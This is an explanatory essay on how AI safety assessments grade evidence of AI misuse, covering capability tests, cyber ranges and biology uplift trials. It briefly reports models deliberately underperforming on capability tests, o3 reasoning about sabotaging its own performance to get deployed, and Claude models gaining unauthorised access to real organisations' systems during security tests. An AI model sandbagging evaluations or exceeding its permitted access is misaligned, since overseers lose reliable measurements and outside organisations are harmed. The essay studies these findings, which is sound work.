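# How scientific assessments grade the evidence on AI misuse

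## The reports and the kinds of claim they grade

The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report) is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind leading chat assistants. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. One of the risks is misuse, where somebody deliberately uses AI to break into computers, develop a biological weapon, run a scam or manipulate the public. The Report makes no policy recommendations, so its readers in government have to decide for themselves how far to rely on a finding. To do that, they need to know what kind of claim it is.

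### Editions, authors and the final say

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver it, according to the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim edition with 75 contributing experts, came out in May 2024, the month of the follow-up summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The second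 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Two shorter reports came out between the full editions because Bengio had concluded that the field moves too fast for one publication a year. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) reviewed advances in capabilities and their implications for biological, cyber and other risks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

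A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 Report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers and to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Civil society and industry representatives also reviewed it. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all build the kind of models the report assesses. The writers considered all the comments and decided which to adopt. The reference list marks industry sources with an asterisk.

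The Chair, who has been Bengio throughout, has the final say. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures that governed the interim and 2025 editions. Under these rules, the Chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the content down to the wording, while the panel advises. If panel members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still dissents may have the difference noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2026 Report, the writers jointly had full discretion under the Chair's leadership, and the Chair kept ultimate responsibility. The governments behind the panel have therefore not endorsed each sentence, as a disclaimer in the 2026 Report makes clear. The 2024 rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits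 of the cited evidence. The rules allow for some sources that lack peer review and include no scale for expressing confidence.

The 2026 Report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its statement that nobody has reported a fully autonomous cyberattack applies only up to that date. The 2025 edition shows how quickly such a cutoff can begin to matter. Its text was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning, including one that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. He also noted that nobody outside OpenAI had information about what o3 could do in the real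 world.

Policymakers face a larger version of this problem, which the Report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio warned in the 2025 edition that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible by the time there is proof.

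Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the dilemma in 2025. The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, reports that each company put stronger safeguards on new models because its own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Those decisions may well have been prudent, but they are poor evidence that the models do help, because failing to rule out an effect is a weaker result than finding one.

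### Four claims about misuse

Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction to the 2026 Report that the "evidence base for these risks is uneven." They count harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks with robust empirical evidence. For other risks, especially those that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

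The strength of the evidence also varies within a single risk. On cyberattacks, the same writers find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but they call it uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe overall. A hurried reader could mistake the first finding for an answer to the second question. It helps to distinguish four claims, shown here for the task of writing malicious code.

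| Claim | Term | What it means for malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do the task | Capability | A tester asks for malware and the model writes a program that works |
| The model helps people do the task | Uplift | People with the model write malware faster or better than people with internet access alone |
| Malicious people use the model for the task | Observed use | Investigators trace part of a criminal's malware to a model |
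| Harm has increased because of that use | Increased harm | Malware attacks do more damage in total than they would have done without AI |

In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the range of tasks an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them. This definition doesn't require a malicious person to be involved. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have an AI system, measured against a baseline such as internet access alone. Observed use means documented cases in which malicious actors used AI, whether or not the AI made the outcome worse.

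This fourfold division is an interpretation of the Report, which does not set it out as a formal scheme. The Report comes closest in the cyber section of its 2026 edition, where a table lists the observed trend for each type of threat, "confirmed AI capabilities", and the part AI may have played in the trend. Even that table mixes different kinds of claim. The capabilities heading covers reports of real criminals using AI models, but also a judgement that AI systems can meaningfully assist attackers, which is a claim about uplift.

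Bengio and colleagues state that AI systems can generate malicious code, disguise it from security software, and adapt it to particular targets. Whether this gives a particular person any uplift depends on what they could already do. Somebody who can copy a working program from elsewhere gains little from a model that writes one, and a skilled programmer may even lose time. Some studies of ordinary software work in the 2026 Report found that developers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistance, but in another, experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex coding tasks with AI, while believing that it had sped them up. The Report also cites a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. These studies show that evidence of a model's competence is not enough to establish that it makes its users more productive, but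 none of the programmers was writing malware, so the figures cannot be applied to criminals.

Even if an experiment did find uplift, with novices who had a model producing working malware much sooner than novices who didn't, the participants would have been doing what the experimenters asked. A criminal has to want to make malware, prefer the model to the tools already available, and keep access to the model. Keeping access is a real obstacle for some malware designs. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and requests code from it to evade antivirus programs. The provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account. Running the model inside the malware would avoid this, but the models available when the 2026 Report was written were too large.

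Evidence that attackers use AI does not establish that harm has grown. The volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose 92.7%, according to one security firm's figures in the 2026 Report, and there are documented cases of attackers using AI to write such malware. The 2026 Report nonetheless judges that AI's contribution to the rise in data and credential theft appears limited and is probably secondary to other factors, though it adds that some attackers would have been unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. More recorded attacks can also mean better detection, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A claim that AI has increased harm needs an estimate of what would have happened without it, which incident reports do not provide.

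If malware written with AI has raised total damage, then somebody used AI and it made a difference. But observed use does not establish uplift, because an expert may use a model for convenience to write routine code that they would otherwise have written by hand an hour later.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose, so it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A new model could give a novice a good deal of uplift over internet search and still add almost no marginal risk, if an equally helpful model is already free to download. That baseline keeps rising. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues estimate that downloadable "open-weight" models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. A study that uses internet access as its baseline therefore doesn't measure how much risk the release of one more model would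 add, which is what a regulator wants to know.

The first claim raises another difficulty, even when no malicious person is involved. The 2026 Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. One reason for the gap is that tests are tidier than real work. In one study, an AI agent produced working code, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A malware author may not care about documentation, so the gap may differ in size for criminals and firms. Another reason is that a model may have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory.

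These examples make models look better than they are, and Bengio and colleagues emphasize this problem in their chapter on capabilities, writing that tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness. For misuse, tests can also understate what a model can do, because testers may fail to draw it out. Outsiders who added supporting software reportedly got more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and because tests can also overstate usefulness, a high score doesn't mean that attacks will follow.

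### Evidence, agreement, probability and severity

Sorting a statement into one of the four kinds of claim shows what it is about. It is a separate judgement how sure anyone should be of the statement, and another how much it matters if true. Everyday phrases such as "a serious risk" tend to combine these two judgements.

Strength of evidence is the amount and quality of the research behind a claim, while expert agreement is how far informed people draw the same conclusion from that research. The two are often correlated, but not always. Specialists can agree completely that the evidence on a question is too thin to settle it. They can also disagree about what the same results mean, as they do over biological weapons. Some experts find the models' test scores alarming, while others do not, because a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult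 procedures. More test scores would not necessarily narrow this disagreement, which is largely about what happens after the model has given its answer.

Severity is the size of the harm if it happens. A biological attack could be very severe even if it is unlikely, so a policymaker might reasonably prepare for it on evidence too weak to justify much action against petty fraud. The evidence for a harm's severity can also be weaker than the evidence that the harm exists. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but note in the same passage that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited.

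Probability is the easiest of the four to mistake for one of the others, because it sometimes comes with a number. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues relay a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient, and they gloss those words as "95-100% confidence". The figure is the likelihood that attackers will become more effective. It doesn't measure how much research supports the prediction, how many specialists share it, or how large the effect will be, so a near-certain improvement could still be small.

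## Tests of what AI models can do

Capability is the easiest of the four claims to test because testing it does not require participants with bad intentions. Testers choose a set of tasks, define success, run the model on each task, usually several times, and calculate how often it succeeds. The score means little on its own because testers can make a test as easy or as hard as they like. They therefore often give the same tasks to people, or estimate how long a skilled person would need, and use this human baseline to interpret the score.

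Bengio and colleagues feature two such results prominently in the 2026 Report, one from virology and one from a software security contest. Both are real achievements, but the Report's wording makes each sound slightly different from what the testers measured.

### A written test about laboratory work

Bengio and colleagues write that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, which means working out why an experiment failed when following a written procedure. The model took the Virology Capabilities Test, which two American non-profit organisations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, presented in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test had 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, which its makers developed with 57 virologists. The set of questions seems to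 have changed since then, so scores from different years may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, lists 279 questions, 172 of which need an image.

The 94% is a rank and is easy to mistake for a score. A model can beat most of the people who took a test and still get most of the questions wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, experts correctly answered only 21.1% of the questions that need no image. A model that got a third of those questions right would have scored well above the experts' average while getting two thirds wrong. Bengio and colleagues also plot models' results on several biological and chemical tests as a percentage of the experts' result, so a model that matches the experts reaches 100%, however badly they did.

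A low expert score could mean that the questions are very hard, or that the experts were answering outside their field. A virologist who has spent a career on influenza, for example, may never have grown a herpesvirus. AI Frontiers reports that the models outperformed virologists in the virologists' own areas of expertise, which suggests that the questions were hard.

The phrase "at troubleshooting" makes the result sound more practical than it was. The model answered questions about laboratory problems that someone had already noticed and described. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem first, perhaps days after the mistake, and then guess which of many details caused it. Even if they learn that they handled the cells too roughly, they still have to learn to handle them gently and then repeat the procedure. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model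 Technical Report* accordingly treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

The result still matters because scientists usually acquire this kind of practical know-how, or "tacit knowledge", only by working in a laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues cite the test as evidence that models can supply some of it. They add that models can now give advice in real time over video and audio, so a user could show the model a failed experiment instead of describing it. That would narrow the gap between the test and laboratory work. A good answer probably helps people most if they already have the manual skill to use it. Experts still debate whether AI mainly helps such people or novices, and only trials with human participants can settle that.

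### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage the development of systems that automatically find and repair software flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the organisers' records and the finalists' code to reconstruct how the competition worked. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and searched 48 scored projects, which the organisers had based on 24 open-source programs such as the network analysis tool Wireshark. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

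To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, typically by crashing. This made the scoring objective, but a crash only proves that a flaw exists. Turning the flaw into a break-in takes further work that the contest did not require, so the results are limited evidence about attacks. The organisers wanted to help defenders, so they awarded three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for proving that one existed.

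In the summary of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent identified "77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software", but in the body they correctly write that the competition organisers had introduced the vulnerabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand and modelled them on previously discovered ones, though a small number were genuine.

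The organisers could calculate the percentage of flaws found only because they had a list of the flaws they had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) records that the systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. That may be the more important result for anyone interested in real software, but it can't be expressed as a percentage, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains.

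Both passages in the 2026 Report credit the 77% to a single AI system, but the competition's results give it as the combined score of all seven. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54, or 77%. Axios also reported the figure as the finalists' total. A single system could have reached it only by finding every flaw that any of the other six found. DARPA's announcement gives no separate share for the winner, Team Atlanta, which may well have found fewer. The Report therefore probably overstates what any one system achieved. It also understates the combined result, because DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, which raises the combined share to 86%.

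The section's list of key points contains another error. Bengio and colleagues write there that the 77% result placed the AI agent in the top 5% of over 400 teams, most of them human. This cannot describe the AI Cyber Challenge, which had 42 entrants and no human teams in its final. The rank presumably belongs to another contest, in which AI agents competed against people, and somebody merged the two results into one sentence. A policymaker who read only the key points would conclude, with no evidence from the competition, that one AI agent had beaten hundreds of human teams at finding flaws in real software.

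DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed that automatic systems built by expert teams can find most of the planted flaws in large programs. The systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique in which software feeds a program many inputs until something breaks. Two of the seven systems searched for flaws with fuzzing alone and used language models in supporting roles, such as suggesting the first inputs. An ordinary criminal with a chatbot has nothing comparable, but that may change because DARPA announced that all seven systems would become open-source software.

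DARPA also points to rapid progress, since the teams found only 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal a year earlier. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the contest. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers replaced a tightly restricted computing environment with one that the teams controlled, and held three practice rounds before the final.

### Why scores can be too high or too low

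Memorised answers can inflate a score, so the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of the flaws from scratch, which is expensive. But they gave the systems a different advantage by supplying the source code and ready-made software for feeding inputs into each project. Bengio and colleagues warn that results from tests with source code do not reliably transfer to settings where attackers cannot see the code. This concern matters less for open-source programs, whose code attackers can also read, than for a company's private systems.

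Most tests also examine skills in isolation. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide short pieces of text ("flags") in deliberately vulnerable systems, and contestants prove that they have broken in by submitting the text. Each challenge usually tests one or two skills, such as working out what a compiled program does. A real intrusion requires many steps in sequence, and the risk of failure grows with each step. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 90% of the time will complete all ten in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

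How good a model's result looks also depends on how hard the contest is. In March 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in picoCTF, a contest for high school students with challenges that range from beginner to expert level. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th out of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%. Less than three weeks later, Claude solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a much harder contest. Bengio and colleagues use this contrast to show that progress in hacking ability is uneven.

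Both results look less extreme when compared with those of other teams. Only 6,533 of the picoCTF teams solved any challenge, and Claude was in the top 5% of those. At PlaidCTF, Claude solved nothing, but neither did about 70% of teams. A ranking can also depend on when the contest ends. In a contest between technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in two days and finished 39th.

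Scores can also be too low because of weak elicitation, the failure to draw out what a model can do. In picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the challenges into an ordinary chat window, and did far better once it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. A test in the chat window alone would have underestimated what an attacker with the right tools could do with the model.

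Most tests also leave out the human help that a real attacker would give the model. In a network defence contest, Anthropic found that Claude could never log on to one server because every login set off an animation of an aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled up the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. The system then summarised the session and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record that it was supposed to be logging on. A human colleague would have dealt with this in seconds. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can understate real-world risk if it counts a model as failing where a person could easily have stepped in.

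Models may also sometimes underperform deliberately. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. In one such test, o3's intermediate reasoning included the option of sabotaging its own performance in order to get deployed. Bengio and colleagues present these as laboratory findings, which don't show that deliberate underperformance has distorted any of the results above. But testers who get a surprisingly low score now also need to rule out deliberate underperformance.

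### Simulated network attacks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to address the problem of testing skills in isolation by building "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment.

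AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either range, finishing "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

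| Model | AISI's report | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a range, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Chance could therefore explain small differences, such as the one between GPT-5.5's three completions and the two that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports from an earlier AISI test.

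The ranges are easier than most real targets. AISI gave the models network access at the start and told them to attack. The networks had no defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once somebody has obtained access, but cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

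AISI's tests may also understate what the models can do. Performance on the ranges was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (small chunks of text that models process) per attempt. AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to track how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. It allows only 2.5 million tokens for each of these tasks so that it can compare models across years. Even under that limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the test can't measure how much further its ability extends.

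These shorter tasks have their own weakness, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of them and estimated the rest. The trend is still hard to dismiss. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend as well.

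The range results show that one of the 2026 Report's key points, that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously, is out of date. It was a fair reading of the evidence up to December 2025, but by April 2026, two months after publication, a model had carried out a simulated attack from reconnaissance to takeover. The statement now needs to be qualified according to how well the target is defended.

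Bengio and colleagues also attribute the limits on autonomous attacks to AI systems' inability to reliably carry out long sequences of steps. This claim is only just accurate, and only because it says "reliably", since even the newer Mythos Preview failed in four of ten attempts. Unreliability does little to protect a network that has no defenders, because an attacker can try again. Reliability would matter much more on a well-defended network, where a failed attempt might alert somebody.

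The contrast between picoCTF and PlaidCTF also no longer describes the best models. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. These tasks are not the PlaidCTF challenges, but the result makes it hard to argue that expert-level problems are beyond AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that people without cyber expertise can now solve challenges that were very difficult for novices using the chatbots of August 2025. RAND also cautions that tests of attack alone don't measure any benefit defenders get from the same models.

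The Report's other statement about autonomy is that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. A simulation cannot overturn this statement, because it is about observed use. However, the distinction between testing and real intrusion has become less clear. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

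## Experiments on how much AI helps people

To learn whether AI makes people better at a task, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare how they do. Researchers call this an uplift study. A model's test score isn't enough because it doesn't measure how well people do with the model's help.

Only a handful of these studies concern biological weapons, and most of them asked people to write a plan or answer questions. The largest of them to put people in a laboratory came out in February 2026, the same month as the second full edition of the Report, so the Report does not cover its results. Novices with AI did no better than novices without it on the trial's main measure, but the trial was too small for this result to be very reassuring.

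### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial in enough detail to show what each step of an uplift study involves. The researchers ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they recruited only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The 153 participants came from the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates and half of them from biological subjects. Results from students paid by the hour to attend may not apply to a lone extremist or a trained biologist.

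In the second step, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the group with AI and 76 to the group without. This should spread talent and motivation about evenly between the groups, so any later difference comes from either the AI or luck, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference luck could produce. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from, because participants submitted their work under code names and two couriers mixed the batches.

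The third step is to choose a baseline, which here was the internet without AI. One group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both groups had the same four hours of training in how to use AI before the assignment.

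Nobody can responsibly ask students to make a dangerous virus, so researchers use a proxy task, which is harmless but requires similar skills. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that model "reverse genetics", the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble two rings of DNA called plasmids, and use cells to produce adeno-associated virus, which causes no known disease and is a common tool in gene therapy. They also had a preliminary task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later one in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

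The last step is to define the outcome, preferably before anyone has seen the data. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the whole core sequence as their main outcome. Researchers who don't commit to an outcome in advance can measure twenty and report the one that happened to come out well.

Uplift can then be expressed in two ways. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ is the success rate at the baseline, then

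- the difference is p₁ − p₀, in percentage points;
- the ratio is p₁ ÷ p₀.

An AI system that raises the success rate from 1% to 2% and one that raises it from 40% to 80% both have a ratio of 2, but the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 40. Ratios sound dramatic when the baseline is low, and differences can make a doubling look trivial, so a reader needs both, or preferably the two success rates.

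### Trials that asked for plans and answers

The first well-known studies date from early 2024. RAND had 36 people with different levels of expertise plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions that often refused to help, so the experiment partly tested their safeguards.

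OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and avoided many refusals by supplying a research version with weaker safeguards. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and of the students' by 0.25. These differences weren't statistically significant either. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

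Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had a different result. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that people with its Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

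In groups of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can change the average a lot. The trial also measured how good a plan looked to a grader, and nobody had to carry it out. Anthropic's other testing gives some reason for caution about assuming that a good plan would lead to a weapon. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's finding that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition pathway but that both of its new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

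*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a larger study of written work, followed in February 2026. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a virology test that SecureBio helped to develop, while the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. The novices must therefore have asked poor questions, or ignored or overruled good answers. They could also gain a lot just by learning to use the model better.

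Fewer studies look at experts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote protocols. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, and those with only the internet earned 37%. The graders did not judge even the best plan fully viable. This trial also tested written work, and no published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory, although they are the people most likely to be able to use good advice. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends piloting new designs for studies of experts now, because some of the most important scenarios will be considerably harder to test.

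### The laboratory trial

Before 2026, the only laboratory studies of this kind were very small. In one pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, half of them with help from OpenAI's o1 model. The results tended to favour the AI group, but ten people are too few to establish much.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was fifteen times as large. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Report that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, helped fund an uplift study that had not yet reported results. This was almost certainly the same trial, since Hong and colleagues name the Forum as a funder. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and gave input on aspects of the design, but had no authority over it.

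Hong and colleagues report that 5.2% of the AI group (4 of 77 people) and 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76) completed the core sequence. The main result of the eight-week trial is therefore based on nine people who completed it, and two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
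| Core sequence completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture completed | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture completed, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | +17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the P value is below 0.05. For cell culture, it is just above 0.05 when everyone is included, and below 0.05 when the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions are excluded. The second comparison deserves less weight because people may drop out for reasons connected with their group, and because the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would have a low P value by chance.

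People with AI also did better on other measures. They finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This makes sense for a skill such as handling cells without contaminating them, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

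Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and it generalises from only five tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a registered result, though still more informative than the comparison of four people with five.

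### Why the null result is weak evidence of no effect

A trial has a null result when it finds no statistically significant difference. This can happen because AI makes no difference, or because the trial was too small to detect the difference it makes. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real.

Suppose that AI really doubled the rate of completion, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

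n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. The middle bracket represents the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial has to detect. So a trial would need roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Because they tested only for an improvement, the requirement falls to about 250 per group. That is still more than three times what they had.

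The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the work was much harder than their pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested. They calculated after the trial that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

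For the core sequence, the ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut completions by three quarters or having more than doubled them. The trial is therefore not proof that AI fails to help novices.

But the trial counts against very large effects. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average improvement per task is unlikely to exceed 2.6 times, which would have been hard to guess from the models' scores on written tests. The 77 people with AI had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and models that did not screen their questions, and 73 of them failed to finish. If mid-2025 models had been able to turn most novices into competent virologists, the trial would have shown it.

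Even a precise ratio would not be an estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' opinions about what a much stronger result would mean. They predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

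### Bad advice, and how quickly a result ages

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot easily pass on. If so, better models might not change the result much. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case newer models could give better advice.

Both probably played a part. The clearest evidence for bad advice comes from Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026. They looked at the plasmid task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, a step that needs no manual skill. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of them went on to make the plasmids, so the difficulty seemed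 to be in the manual work.

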